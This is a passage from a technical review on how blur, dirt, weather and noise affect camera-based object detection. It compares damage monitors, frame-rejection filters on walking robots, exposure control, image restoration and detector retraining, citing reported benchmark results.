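| Detector confidence (RetinaNet) | 52.9% | 61.5% | 77.7% |
| Flow on early ResNet features | 49.7% | 55.1% | 73.6% |
| Entropy | 54.6% | 57.2% | 59.7% |

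Detector confidence was nearly useless for detecting mild damage and much worse than the new monitor at detecting severe damage, partly because damage can remove the weakest boxes from the output. With the alarm set to flag 5% of clean images, confidence missed 90% of the damaged images at severity 1 and 53% at severity 5, while the new monitor missed 26% and 9%.

If only 1% of frames were degraded, about five in six of the new monitor's alarms would be false, even at severity 5, much as in the earlier example of rare faults.

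Most of the improvement seems to come from training on damaged images. The plain classifier, which used the same detector features and kinds of damage, came within about three points of the new monitor at severity 1 and seven at severity 5.

The poor result for flows on ResNet features fits an experiment by Kees and colleagues. When they replaced their twelve statistics with features from the ResNet-18 image classifier, the flow could not reliably detect any of the six faults they studied. They concluded that such features are unsuitable for judging quality, which is probably too broad, since Becker and colleagues got their best scores by training a small network on a detector's internal features. Neither team compared a flow on hand-picked statistics with the new monitor, so it's unclear which works better.

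The new monitor was much better at detecting blur than light dirt. At severity 1, it separated images with defocus blur from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.9%. For spatter, which imitates drops and mud on the lens, the AUROC was 55% at severity 1, 61% at severity 2 and 87% at severity 3. Light spatter leaves most of the frame clean, so a score for the whole image may hardly change.

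Real weather was harder than most of the artificial damage. On hand-picked images of heavy rain, heavy snow and dense fog from three driving datasets, AUROC was 64–91%. Adding artificial weather to training raised the range to 72–97%.

Detecting damage is also different from predicting missed objects. Becker and colleagues compared the monitor's AUROC with YOLOv10's loss of mAP for 24 kinds of damage at five strengths each. The rank correlation was 0.85, so the damage that the monitor detects most easily also tends to harm object detection most. But each of the 120 points in that comparison is an average over many images, so the correlation is little help in judging whether the detector missed a pedestrian in a particular frame. The researchers say that the score is not a calibrated predictor of failure.

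The score could replace L in the threshold rule, but it would need adjusting first. A rule that lowers the threshold as images get worse needs a score that keeps changing in the same direction. For defocus blur, the average distance from clean images tended to shrink as severity rose from 1 to 5, so a detector using this score might be slightly less cautious when the blur is severe than when it is mild.

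## Discarding blurred frames on a walking robot

A system can discard a blurred frame and act on an older, sharper one, rather than lower its confidence threshold to keep using the blurred frame. *LOVON* does this on legged robots that search for named objects. A large language model splits an instruction, such as running to a backpack, then a chair, then a person, into steps. The YOLO11 detector finds the object for the current step, and a small network uses the detector's bounding box to set the robot's walking speed and how it turns.

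*OneOcc* (2025), a paper on mapping a robot's surroundings from one panoramic camera, shows that a four-legged robot's gait moves the camera up and down during the exposure, which smears distant objects mainly vertically. In *LOVON*, the first few frames after the robot sets off are particularly blurred. If the detector misses the target in these frames, the software treats the target as lost, and the robot turns on the spot to search for a target that is still in front of it.

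### How the filter works

The filter converts each frame to greyscale and calculates its Laplacian variance. If the result is below 150, the software replaces the frame with the last one that passed. A moving average then smooths the detector's boxes and confidence scores over time.

Smoothing helps with single misses but delays the detection of new objects. Suppose the software averages the last five confidence scores and needs at least 0.5 to accept a target. Scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0.8 and 0.8 average 0.64, so the robot keeps walking despite the miss. If a new object appears and scores 0.8 in every frame, the average rises from 0.16 to 0.32, 0.48 and then 0.64. The robot accepts the object only in the fourth frame, 0.2 seconds late at 15 frames per second.

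The researchers chose the cut-off of 150 by testing on their robot, so it may not suit another camera or place. Dimmer light lowers the score, so the filter may reject sharp frames at dusk. Noise raises the score, and noise of only 3 grey levels is enough for a completely blurred frame to pass. Vertical blur removes horizontal edges but leaves vertical ones almost untouched, so a fence blurred this way can still score highly.

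The rule also doesn't limit how long the robot can use an old frame. If the robot walks up to a plain white wall, every new frame may score below 150, even if it is sharp.

### What the walking tests measured

To choose the cut-off, the researchers had the robot approach a backpack, a chair and a person, each at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 m/s. The camera took about 15 frames per second. The target stayed in view throughout, but YOLO11 failed to find it in many frames while the robot was moving.

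Sharpness and confidence were loosely linked. An earlier version of *LOVON* describes the link as clear, but the later version says it fluctuates significantly.

With the cut-off at 150, the "qualified frame ratio" rose by about 15% in all nine combinations. Adding smoothing brought the overall gain to 25%. *LOVON* doesn't define the ratio or say whether these gains are percentages or percentage points. The ratio is probably the share of accepted frames in which the detector finds the target with enough confidence. It can't be the share of frames that pass the filter, because a higher cut-off would lower that share but raises the ratio.

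This ratio covers only the frames the filter keeps, so it is not recall. The target was in view in every frame, so recall would be the share of all frames in which the detector found it. A filter can therefore raise the ratio without helping the detector find the target in any more frames.

A second test gives better evidence that the filter is useful, because it measured how long the robot took to reach a lost target. The table compares the same system with and without frame filtering.

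| Target and distance | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack, 4 m | 45.9 s | 22.2 s |
| Backpack, 6 m | 83.1 s | 32.6 s |
| Chair, 4 m | 26.3 s | 21.7 s |
| Chair, 6 m | 45.3 s | 30.6 s |
| Person, 4 m | 17.7 s | 17.5 s |
| Person, 6 m | 26.2 s | 26.5 s |

From 6 m away, the robot searched for the backpack an average of 2.25 times per run without the filter, and never more than once with it. The filter made no real difference for the person, whom YOLO11 already found easily. *LOVON* also reports a fivefold saving for the backpack, but that figure compares the full system with a version that had no filter and could search in only one direction.

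### Fewer misses on fewer frames

Suppose 80% of a camera's frames are sharp and 20% are blurred, and the detector misses the target in 5% of the sharp frames and half of the blurred ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 frames under three rules. The imperfect filter rejects 80% of the blurred frames and, by mistake, 10% of the sharp ones.

| Rule | Frames accepted | Misses in accepted frames | Frames with a fresh detection |
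|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 860 |
| Reject all blurred frames | 800 | 40 (5%) | 760 |
| Imperfect filter | 760 | 56 (7%) | 704 |

Perfect rejection of blurred frames cuts the miss rate on accepted frames from 14% to 5%, but it leaves a fifth of all frames without a new detection result. It also discards 100 blurred frames in which the detector would have found the target.

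*LOVON* replaces each discarded frame's result with the one from the last accepted frame. In this example, that frame has a 95% chance of containing a detection, while a blurred frame has a 50% chance. Reusing the old box is better than relying on the blurred frame if the target has hardly moved since then, as when a robot walks slowly towards a chair.

Holding the last accepted frame works poorly for objects that appear during the blur. If a pedestrian steps into the road just after that frame, the held image doesn't show them, and the detector can't find them until another frame passes the filter. If the system had used the blurred frames, the detector might have found the pedestrian in one of them.

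A compromise is to run the detector on every frame and keep any boxes it finds in the blurred ones. In the moved-sensor experiment on ageing cameras, boxes in defocused images were nearly always right. A box in a blurred frame can therefore be good evidence that something is there, but finding no box is weak evidence that the road is clear.

*Stipple* (2026), a system that builds 3D scenes from video, makes a similar distinction. It predicts blur from the camera's motion and exposure time, and skips frames with more than 6 pixels of blur when it reconstructs the scene, but can still use them to track the camera's position.

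### How far a machine travels on an old frame

If a 15 Hz camera produces ten blurred frames in a row, the held frame is 0.67 seconds old by the tenth. How far the robot moves in that time depends on its speed.

| Frames rejected in a row | Age of held frame | At 0.7 m/s | At 14 m/s | At 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 s | 0.05 m | 0.9 m | 2 m |
| 3 | 0.20 s | 0.14 m | 2.8 m | 6 m |
| 10 | 0.67 s | 0.47 m | 9.3 m | 20 m |

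The walking robot is half a metre closer to the chair than the held frame shows, and it can correct this error when the next sharp frame arrives. In the same time, a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) travels 20 m. If the car's held frame shows a stationary lorry 50 m ahead, the lorry is now 30 m away.

Even on a slow robot, turning can make an old frame misleading. At 0.3 radians per second, a robot turns by about 11° in 0.67 seconds. A person half a metre wide and 3 m away spans less than 10° of the view, so the bounding box from the old frame no longer overlaps the person.

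Old frames also distort estimates of speed. Suppose a pedestrian crosses the road at 1.5 m/s during those ten frames. The box in the held image stays still, so tracking software measures a speed of zero. When the next sharp frame arrives, the pedestrian has moved 1.1 m, apparently within a fifteenth of a second, and the measured speed jumps to about 16 m/s. To avoid this, the software has to record when the camera took each frame and calculate speed from those times.

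How often such long gaps occur depends on whether blurred frames come singly or in runs. If 20% of frames were blurred independently of one another, a run of ten or more would begin about once every nine days of continuous filming. If 20% were still blurred but each blurred frame had a 90% chance of being followed by another, such a run would begin about every nine seconds. The average blur and the share of rejected frames are the same in both cases. Real blur comes in runs, because a rough stretch of ground or a long turn affects many frames in succession.

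Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how gaps in detection affect driving. They connected a driving simulator to Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, and made a vehicle ahead vanish from the system's view at random. They varied the detection rate, meaning the share of time the vehicle was visible, and the average gap length. Raising the detection rate helped avoid collisions only up to about 75%. Gap length mattered much more, and the car could often avoid a collision at a low detection rate if every gap was short.

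Frequent short interruptions can still be dangerous if the software treats the object as new each time it reappears. In another test by Piazzoni and colleagues, a pedestrian crossed in front of the car. The system detected the pedestrian in every frame but often failed to recognize them as the same person from one frame to the next. As the chance of this failure approached one half, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, and the car did not brake.

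*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) suggests how short a dangerous gap in detection can be. In its motorway simulations, the system lost sight of the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, or six frames at 15 Hz. Braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27% of runs ended in a collision. The gaps came from interference with a laser scanner, so the results show the consequences of missing an object but not how often blur causes a detector to miss one.

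Holding the last frame would keep the car ahead in the system's view, but at an outdated distance. A safer filter would set a maximum age for the held frame and treat the view as unknown after that. If the machine may travel at most 2 m on old information, the walking robot can hold a frame for almost 3 seconds, while a car on a motorway at 30 m/s can hold it for a fifteenth of a second. At 15 Hz, the car can reject only one frame in a row.

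### Choosing which frames to reject

A filter that recognises blur more reliably than a fixed cut-off would throw away fewer good frames. In *Edges Before Embeddings*, Tran Thanh (2026) trained a small neural network to label images sharp, blurred or uncertain. The network receives the colour image and a map of the Laplacian's strength at each pixel, so its label can depend on where the edges are and what kind of scene they belong to. Laplacian variance is a single number for the whole image, so it can mistake a smooth, sharp scene for a blurred one.

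The network estimates the probability that an image is blurred, and it abstains if neither "blurred" nor "not blurred" reaches 60%. It learns to estimate this probability in training, but the developer sets the 60% threshold and can raise it to make the network abstain more often.

The network reached an F1-score of 0.980 on test images from GoPro Large, which pairs sharp video frames with motion-blurred versions. It detected 96% of the blurred images and wrongly rejected about 0.2% of the sharp ones. These results exclude images it labelled uncertain. Adding the edge map raised the F1-score by 1.3 points.

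Tran Thanh reports that the network takes about 7 milliseconds on one processor core at a single image size, with an F1-score of 0.975. The best score requires running it at five sizes, which takes about 35 milliseconds. That is about half the time between frames at 15 Hz and slightly more than all of it at 30 Hz. Computing the Laplacian variance takes less than a millisecond.

The test used one motion-blur dataset and no object detector, so it doesn't show whether the rejected frames are the ones where a detector would miss objects. The network is also meant for services that read documents or answer questions about pictures. In those services, an uncertain image can go to a larger model or a person, and a user can retake a blurred one. A moving robot has to decide immediately how to handle an uncertain frame. It could run the detector on the frame, keep any boxes it finds, and slow down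 if there are none.

Filtering recorded video is easier because the filter can examine the whole clip first. *StrucPhysVideo* (2026), which prepares video for training a model of how objects move, rejects a clip only if both its median sharpness and the sharpness of its worst frames are low, so it keeps clips that blur briefly during a fast movement. A robot could similarly check its last second of video to distinguish a single shaken frame from a lasting fault, but it would still need a rule for whether to discard the current frame.

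### Preventing motion blur with a shorter exposure

Rejection removes blurred frames after they are captured, but a shorter exposure can prevent much of the motion blur. For example, cutting the exposure from 16 milliseconds to 4 shortens a 12-pixel smear to 3 pixels.

The shorter exposure also collects only a quarter of the light. The camera can restore the brightness by multiplying the signal by four, using a setting called gain or ISO, but this also multiplies the noise. A wider lens opening, which the camera simulator *DiffPhysCam* (2025) includes, lets in more light but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus.

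Photons arrive at random, so the count at a pixel that collects N photons on average varies by about √N. Reading out the sensor adds more noise. The table assumes readout noise of 5 photons and enough gain to give the pixel a grey value of 100 in every case.

| Scene | Exposure | Photons | Noise (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 16 ms | 10,000 | 1 |
| Bright | 4 ms | 2,500 | 2 |
| Dark | 16 ms | 100 | 11 |
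| Dark | 4 ms | 25 | 28 |

In daylight, cutting the blur from 12 pixels to 3 costs almost nothing. At night, the same change could hide a pedestrian in noise.

The best compromise between blur and noise depends on the detector. *Monitoring and Adapting the Physical State of a Camera for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wischow, Gallego and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that searches for it automatically. The team first added known amounts of blur and noise to labelled images and recorded each detector's average precision. On the vehicle, two neural networks estimate the current blur and noise. The system then uses the recorded results to choose a better combination and changes the exposure time and gain to reach it.

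They tested the system on a wheeled robot in a dimly lit car park, where YOLOv4 had to detect parked cars. They measured the fixed-setting result before the new system adjusted the camera. They then repeated the test with the camera's built-in control, and labelled about 200 cars for each of the three settings.

| Camera control | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Built-in automatic control | 26% |
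| Fixed at 8 ms | 48% |
| Adjusted for the detector | 61% |

The built-in control did worst because it added motion blur by lengthening the exposure to reach a set average brightness. The new system estimated a blur of 15 pixels and, with a target of 7, cut the exposure to about 3.7 milliseconds and raised the gain by the same factor. This change took about three seconds on the robot's computer. A car at 30 m/s would travel 90 m in that time, so a car would need a much faster version.

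A detector can do better on a blurrier frame if the frame is also less noisy. In a simulated scene, Wischow and colleagues started with 3 pixels of blur and strong noise of 20 grey levels, and YOLOv4 detected the cars with a confidence of about 0.25. The system then lengthened the exposure from 4 to 16 milliseconds and lowered the gain, which raised blur to 12 pixels but cut noise to 5 grey levels. Confidence doubled to about 0.5. A filter that rejected frames for blur alone would have been more likely to reject frames taken at the better setting.

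Noise can also prevent the network from estimating blur accurately. For an 11-pixel defocus blur, the average error in the estimated contrast rose from 0.6 percentage points without noise to 60 points with sensor noise of 10 grey levels. The team recommend measuring noise before trusting a blur estimate. When noise is high, their system first smooths the image slightly, which reduces the noise enough to make small or medium blur measurable again.

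A newer approach trains the exposure control and the detector together. Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, also selected the camera's sensor during training. They compared the result with two alternatives on driving images from the Waymo dataset with noise and motion blur added in software. The table gives the mAP.

| Conditions | Standard camera, learned exposure | Chosen sensor, exposure set by brightness | Sensor and exposure trained together |
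|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.316 | 0.297 | 0.331 |
| Noise × 20 | 0.272 | 0.289 | 0.319 |
| Motion blur × 4 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.317 |

The learned exposure control in the first column could not learn how exposure time affects motion blur. When noise increased, it lengthened the exposure, which added blur. Yan and colleagues' method tries small changes to exposure and gain during training and learns from those that improve detection. When motion blur was strong, it chose shorter exposures and higher gain. It also chose sensors with larger pixels, which collect more light, so exposure control accounts for only part of the improvement.

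## Repairing images before detection, or retraining the detector

A shorter exposure can't prevent every poor image, and a system that keeps rejecting poor frames has to act on old ones. Image restoration software can instead make a poor image look clean before it reaches the detector. Developers can also retrain the detector on blurred, noisy or dirty images. Both approaches can recover many missed objects, but in most direct comparisons retraining recovers more, and it adds no delay.

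### From inverse filtering to trained networks

The blur formula from the first section, y = k ∗ x + n, is easiest to reverse one striped pattern at a time. Blur multiplies the contrast of each pattern by a factor K, the frequency response, and the sensor then adds noise:

Y = K·X + N

X is the strength of the pattern in the sharp image, Y its strength in the recorded image, and N the noise. The most direct repair, inverse filtering, divides by K:

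Y / K = X + N / K

Dividing by K returns the pattern to full strength, but it also divides the noise, which becomes enormous when K is close to zero.

A Wiener filter limits the damage by multiplying by K / (K² + r) instead, where r is the expected noise power divided by the expected pattern power. For strong patterns, this is almost the same as dividing by K. The filter does little to restore patterns weaker than the noise, so they stay faint.

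The table assumes a Gaussian blur 2 pixels wide, patterns with a strength of 20 grey levels, and noise of 1 grey level in each pattern.

| Stripes repeat every | K | Pattern after blur | Noise after inverse filter | Pattern after Wiener filter | Noise after Wiener filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 0.73 | 14.7 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| 8 pixels | 0.29 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 19.4 | 3.3 |
| 4 pixels | 0.007 | 0.14 | 139 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

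Inverse filtering restores the finest stripes to 20 grey levels, but noise of 139 hides them. The Wiener filter keeps the noise low but does not recover the stripes.

Both filters require the blur kernel. Vasiljevic and colleagues note that even with a known kernel, recovering the sharp image is an ill-posed problem, meaning many sharp images could have produced the same blurred one. If the kernel is unknown, the software has to estimate it as well.

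Most image restoration now uses neural networks. Developers blur sharp photographs, or average successive frames of high-speed video, and train a network to recover the sharp image from each blurred one. The network learns what edges, wheels and faces usually look like and uses this to fill in detail that a Wiener filter would leave out.

### What processing can and cannot add

Suppose a patch of the scene has stripes with grey values of 60, 90 and 150, repeating every three pixels. A three-pixel average turns the whole patch into a uniform 100, which is also how a plain wall with a grey value of 100 looks after the same blur. A restoration network that receives this patch can draw stripes or a wall, but it can't determine from the patch which is right.

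Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality:

I(S; f(Y)) ≤ I(S; Y)

If restoration uses only the recorded image, the restored image cannot contain more information about the scene than the recorded one did. Information here means mutual information, the number of bits that one thing gives about another.

A detector trained on sharp photographs may be unable to use the information in a blurred one. Restoration can help by making the image look more like the training data. But if developers train the detector on blurred images, it can learn to use that information directly, and restoration then helps much less.

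Vasiljevic and colleagues tested this on an image classifier. They took ImageNet photographs with a shorter side of 384 pixels, blurred them with a disk 8 pixels in radius, and measured how often the correct class was among the network's top five predictions.

| Network | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Sharp | 90.6% |
| Original | Blurred | 61.6% |
| Original | Deblurred | 87.0% |
| Retrained on sharp images and several defocus blurs | Blurred | 87.2% |
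| Retrained on this blur only | Blurred | 88.3% |

Most of the information needed to name the object had survived the blur, but the original network had not learned to use it. Deblurring did almost as well as retraining, but under ideal conditions, because the researchers gave the software the true blur kernel. Deblurring also took about four minutes per image. The photographs show large objects, and the same blur could remove the information needed to identify a distant pedestrian a few pixels wide.

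The inequality compares the best possible detectors, but real ones have limited size and training data. A restoration network can learn from millions of unlabelled photographs, so it may bring in general knowledge that a small detector lacks. This could explain a result in *Rethinking Satellite Image Restoration for Onboard AI* (2026), which trained three separate copies of YOLOv11n, the smallest version of that detector, on original, degraded and restored satellite images. The copy trained on restored images clearly beat the one trained on degraded images.

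### Motion blur, with and without repair

*Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (Sayed and Brostow, 2020) provides the most useful comparison of deblurring and retraining for detectors. Sayed and Brostow simulated the path of a shaking camera and blurred COCO photographs along it, with exposures that covered between 4% and 100% of the path. They tested the original Faster R-CNN and a version retrained on 10% sharp and 90% blurred images, each with and without a deblurring network applied to the images first. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

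| Method | Sharp | 4% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 58.5 | 51.0 | 32.6 | 15.8 | 8.8 | 4.6 |
| Deblurring, original detector | 55.5 | 49.2 | 42.1 | 30.3 | 12.7 | 6.3 |
| Retrained detector | 56.5 | 54.9 | 52.4 | 46.9 | 37.6 | 31.4 |
| Deblurring, retrained detector | 53.9 | 51.5 | 48.4 | 40.4 | 23.9 | 15.9 |

(The paper's supplement prints identical figures for three kinds of camera shake, so these may be averages or one set copied three times.)

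Deblurring nearly doubled the original detector's score at medium blur, but retraining tripled it. At the shortest exposure, deblurring slightly lowered the score. Running the retrained detector on deblurred images was worse than retraining alone at every blur level. The retrained detector had never seen the deblurring network's output, so this doesn't prove that deblurring destroyed information. A detector trained on deblurred images might have done better.

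Sayed and Brostow also found that adding blur can shift objects away from their labelled boxes. If a blur kernel starts at an object's original position and runs 20 pixels to the right, the centre of the smear is 10 pixels from the centre of the box. They centred their kernels to prevent this. A detector retrained without centring scored 25.7 at the strongest blur, compared with 31.4 with centring. They say COCO-C's motion blur has the same flaw, so part of the loss measured there may come from misplaced labels.

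On photographs with more realistic blur, the ranking of the methods depended on the dataset:

| Method | RealBlur | REDS |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 29.0 | 24.4 |
| Deblurring, original detector | 28.8 | 31.8 |
| Retrained detector | 35.6 | 29.2 |

Deblurring was useless on RealBlur and beat retraining on REDS. The makers of REDS produced its blur by averaging video frames, much like the images that the deblurring network had learned from, while RealBlur contains real long exposures. The network may simply have been better at removing the kind of blur it knew. (Neither dataset has labels, so Sayed and Brostow used the boxes that a stronger detector drew on the sharp versions.)

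On a third dataset, GoPro, deblurring cut the score from 19.6 to 2.2. The drop is probably due to a fault in the test. The deblurring network had been trained on GoPro, its output on sharp GoPro images also scored badly, and deblurring raised the score from 22.3 to 26.7 in a second test built from the same videos.

### Newer detectors

Restoration often helps current detectors a great deal if they were trained only on clean images. *CoRE-UIR* (2026) reports that its restoration network recovered 76% of the mAP that YOLO11s lost on artificially degraded aerial photographs. In *Compositional-Degradation UAV Image Restoration* (2026), several kinds of damage at once cut YOLOv8n's mAP on drone images from 0.542 to 0.097, and the best restoration raised it to 0.252, recovering about a third of the loss. Earlier, *Attention-based Adaptive Selection of Operations for Image Restoration* (2018) reported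 a gain of around 30 points for SSD300, an older detector, on images with blur, noise and compression. All three papers promote a restoration method, and such a method should look best when tested with a fixed detector trained on clean images.

Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) had no restoration method of their own to promote in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*. They added artificial fog to photographs of small drones and trained three sizes of YOLO11, replacing 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the training images with foggy versions so that the total number stayed the same. They then tested every detector on foggy images and on the same images after a dehazing network had cleaned them.

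Dehazing always helped a detector trained only on clean images. When the training set included some foggy images, dehazing added little and sometimes lowered the score. Fog mainly caused missed drones rather than false detections, and training on foggy images prevented more of these misses than dehazing did.

The team also tracked drones through video. The table shows results for one video, using the smallest YOLO11 model. The score is 1 minus the number of misses, false boxes and identity mix-ups per real object, so 1 is perfect. In the medium fog, the farthest parts of the scene keep about 20% of their contrast, and in the thick fog they keep about 3%.

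| Foggy share of training images | Medium fog | Medium fog, dehazed | Thick fog | Thick fog, dehazed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Half | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| All | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

One video is too little data to draw conclusions from the small differences in the lower rows, but the top row shows how much the benefit of restoration depends on the detector's training. Pouladi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gupta and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion for bad weather in general. The review *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026) adds that the choice of dehazing method matters much less once the detector has been trained on dehazed images.

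Developers can also train the restoration network and the detector together, so that the restoration network learns to produce images the detector can use. *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) does this with YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 and reports gains of 2.0 to 2.9 points over competing methods on images taken in real haze or darkness.

### Images that look better but don't help

A restored image can be closer to the original, or look much clearer to a person, without improving detection. In *Rethinking Image Restoration for Object Detection*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2022) trained YOLOv3 on clean photographs, froze it, and ran it on images restored by two dehazing and two brightening networks. The table gives mAP.

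| Images | Unrestored | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial haze | 66.9 | 77.1 (MSBDN) | 69.3 (GridDehaze) |
| Real haze | 42.8 | 43.9 (MSBDN) | 42.1 (GridDehaze) |
| Artificial darkness | 56.9 | 59.5 (SCI) | 58.2 (ZeroDCE) |
| Real darkness | 46.3 | 48.5 (SCI) | 41.0 (ZeroDCE) |

MSBDN raised the detector's score by ten points on artificial haze but by only one on real haze. On artificially darkened images, ZeroDCE's output was much closer to the originals than SCI's, with a PSNR of 18.2 decibels against 13.4. But ZeroDCE helped the detector less on those images, and it lowered the score by five points on real dark images. Someone choosing between the two networks by PSNR on artificial images would therefore have picked the one that made detection worse on real images.

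Sun and colleagues also showed that a detector's score may depend little on visible quality. They changed the pixels of real hazy images by at most 2 grey levels out of 255, in whatever direction brought YOLOv3's output closer to the true labels. The haze remained, but mAP rose from 42.8 to 78.5. This is consistent with the information argument because the method used the true labels, which a car doesn't have. When they trained MSBDN to imitate such changes without labels, its score on real haze rose only from 43.9 to 44.1.

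The measured benefit of deblurring can also depend on how closely a predicted box must match the true one. *Discontinuous Galerkin Neural Operator for Pathology Defocus Deblurring* (2026) tested several networks on out-of-focus microscope images of cells. The best raised a cell detector's mean AP from 0.315 to 0.554. Another, SwinIR, made cells easier to find but did not make their outlines more accurate. It raised AP from 0.57 to 0.79 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but lowered it from 0.071 to 0.064 at a threshold of 0.9.

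Restoration can make detection worse on many individual images even when it helps on average. In *TaskGuard*, Pham (2026) added noise, motion blur, defocus blur or rain at three strengths to 200 COCO photographs. He restored them with Restormer, a widely used restoration network, and ran YOLO11s on the degraded and restored versions. In 18% of cases, restoration lowered the image's F1-score or increased the number of missed objects. In one example, the detector correctly identified a cow in the rainy image but called it a horse, with higher confidence, in the restored one. In another, it detected a car in a corner of the restored image where there was none.

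A finer measure is the error that the detector is trained to minimise. Restoration increased this error in 8% of the images with motion blur, 25% of those with defocus blur and 33% of those with rain.

Pham's system, TaskGuard, decides for each image whether to use the restored version. It calculates which pixel changes would move the detector's output on the degraded image towards its output on the restored one, and checks how well the restorer's actual changes match. A small statistical model, trained only on noisy images, predicts the benefit of restoration from this and other measurements. On blur and rain, the system cut the share of harmful restorations from 18% to 12% and kept 99% of the AP achieved by restoring every image. On 198 real rainy photographs, it used the restored version for only eight, which provided 78% of the total gain. However, a false object in the restored image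 can also distort the calculation.

*MWFormer* (2024) presents a network that removes rain, snow and other weather effects, and reports similar failures in competing restoration methods. On real snowy images, its network helped YOLOv5 find more objects, but the other methods led to fewer detections and some wrong classes.

### Removing dirt in software

Dirt is harder to repair than blur because opaque mud hides the detail that sharpening needs. For *Desoiling Dataset* (2019), Uřičář, Uličný and colleagues mounted four cameras in a row on the boot of a car. They kept one clean and soiled the others with mud, muddy water, water drops or foam, then recorded more than 40 one-minute videos around a test track.

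Neighbouring cameras have slightly different views, so the clean and dirty images don't line up pixel by pixel. The researchers therefore used CycleGAN, which can learn from unpaired images. One network turns dirty images into clean ones, and another turns clean images into dirty ones. Two more networks are trained to distinguish the results from real images. Training also penalizes differences between an original image and the version converted one way and then back.

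Uřičář and colleagues measured segmentation, not object detection. Cleaning the images raised the IoU for road from 0.51 to 0.56, for lane markings from 0.74 to 0.77 and for kerbs from 0.87 to 0.90. They had no hand-drawn labels, so they compared the results with the same segmentation network's output on the clean camera's image. The gains are modest and come from one car on one short track. They don't mention keeping each video in either the training or the test set, so the cleaning network may have been trained on similar dirt in similar places. They also cite a 2019 benchmark in which no method for removing rain improved object detection.

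A second experiment used neighbouring video frames to fill in a blocked area. As the car carrying the camera moves, an object hidden behind a spot of dirt in one frame may be visible in the next. This avoids the limit set by the information argument, because the other frames contain information missing from the current one. In the examples, the software restored a car that a black mask had partly or completely covered. These were early results without detection scores, and a pedestrian who stayed behind the dirt in every frame would remain hidden until the lens was cleaned.

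### What retraining costs and how far it transfers

Retraining a detector on blurred images can make it less accurate on sharp ones. Sayed and Brostow's retrained detector lost 2 points on sharp COCO photographs and 5 on sharp REDS images. Sayed and Brostow removed the loss on COCO by training four detectors, one for sharp images and mild blur and three for different kinds of strong blur. A small network estimates the blur in each image and selects the detector. The combined system scored 58.6 on sharp COCO photographs, against 58.5 for the original detector, and 35.9 at the strongest blur. It has to store four detectors, and the small network chooses the wrong blur category for about 7% of images.

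The choice of training blur also affects which other blurs a network can handle. Vasiljevic and colleagues retrained their classifier on several mixtures and tested each version on blurs it had and hadn't seen:

| Training images | Sharp | Defocus, radius 8 | Camera shake | Horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 90.9% | 61.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Sharp, defocus of radius 4 | 91.4% | 66.9% | 73.2% | 81.1% |
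| Sharp, defocus of radius 2 to 8 | 90.6% | 87.0% | 80.8% | 80.7% |
| Sharp, camera shake | 90.6% | 82.4% | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Defocus of radius 8 only | 16.1% | 88.4% | 60.5% | 28.0% |

Training on camera shake transferred well to defocus and horizontal motion, probably because the shake's random paths removed detail in many directions. Training on defocus helped with camera shake but slightly harmed performance on horizontal motion. A network trained on mild defocus gained only 6 points on strong defocus. The last row shows why developers keep sharp images in the training data.

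These classifiers only had to name an object. Vasiljevic and colleagues retrained a segmentation network, which also has to locate objects. It lost 1.8 points on sharp images and recovered much less of its accuracy on blurred ones than the classifiers did. At the strongest blur, its mIoU rose from 23% to 43%, far below the 68% it reached on sharp images. Detectors also have to locate objects, so their results may be closer to the segmentation network's than to the classifiers'.

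Retraining sometimes appears to improve results on clean images. In *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023) simulated 13 camera faults, including blur, dirt, ice, condensation and a broken lens, in 103 variants. They trained traffic-sign classifiers on clean images alone or on clean images plus all the variants. With the variants added, errors on clean test images fell from 82 to none out of 12,570 in the German collection and from 46 to 9 out of 1,159 in another. But all the classifiers trained for ten passes through their data, and the set with the variants was 104 times as large, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than from the faults.

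Atif and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on each fault. For at least 11 of the 12 faults other than condensation, the classifier trained on a given fault did best on it. For example, adding dirty images to the training set raised the lowest accuracy on dirt from 74% to 96%. However, the training and test images were overlaid with the same 36 pictures of dirt, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would handle dirt patterns it hadn't seen.

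### Delay and invented objects

Retraining doesn't increase the time a detector takes per image, whereas restoration can take much longer than detection. Sayed and Brostow's deblurring step made their system 12 times slower. On Pham's graphics card, YOLO11s took 27 milliseconds per image, and restoration and detection together took about 667. TaskGuard raises the total to about 803 milliseconds, because the image must be restored before TaskGuard can determine whether to use the restored version.

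Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Motion Blur Robust Wheat Pest Damage Detection with Dynamic Fuzzy Feature Fusion* that earlier restoration systems had a delay of about 300 milliseconds. They avoided this delay by modifying YOLOv11 and training it on blurred pictures of wheat. The resulting detector runs at 47 frames per second. The paper reports the improvement as 10.4% in one place and 12.7% in another, and it is unknown how much of it comes from the new design.

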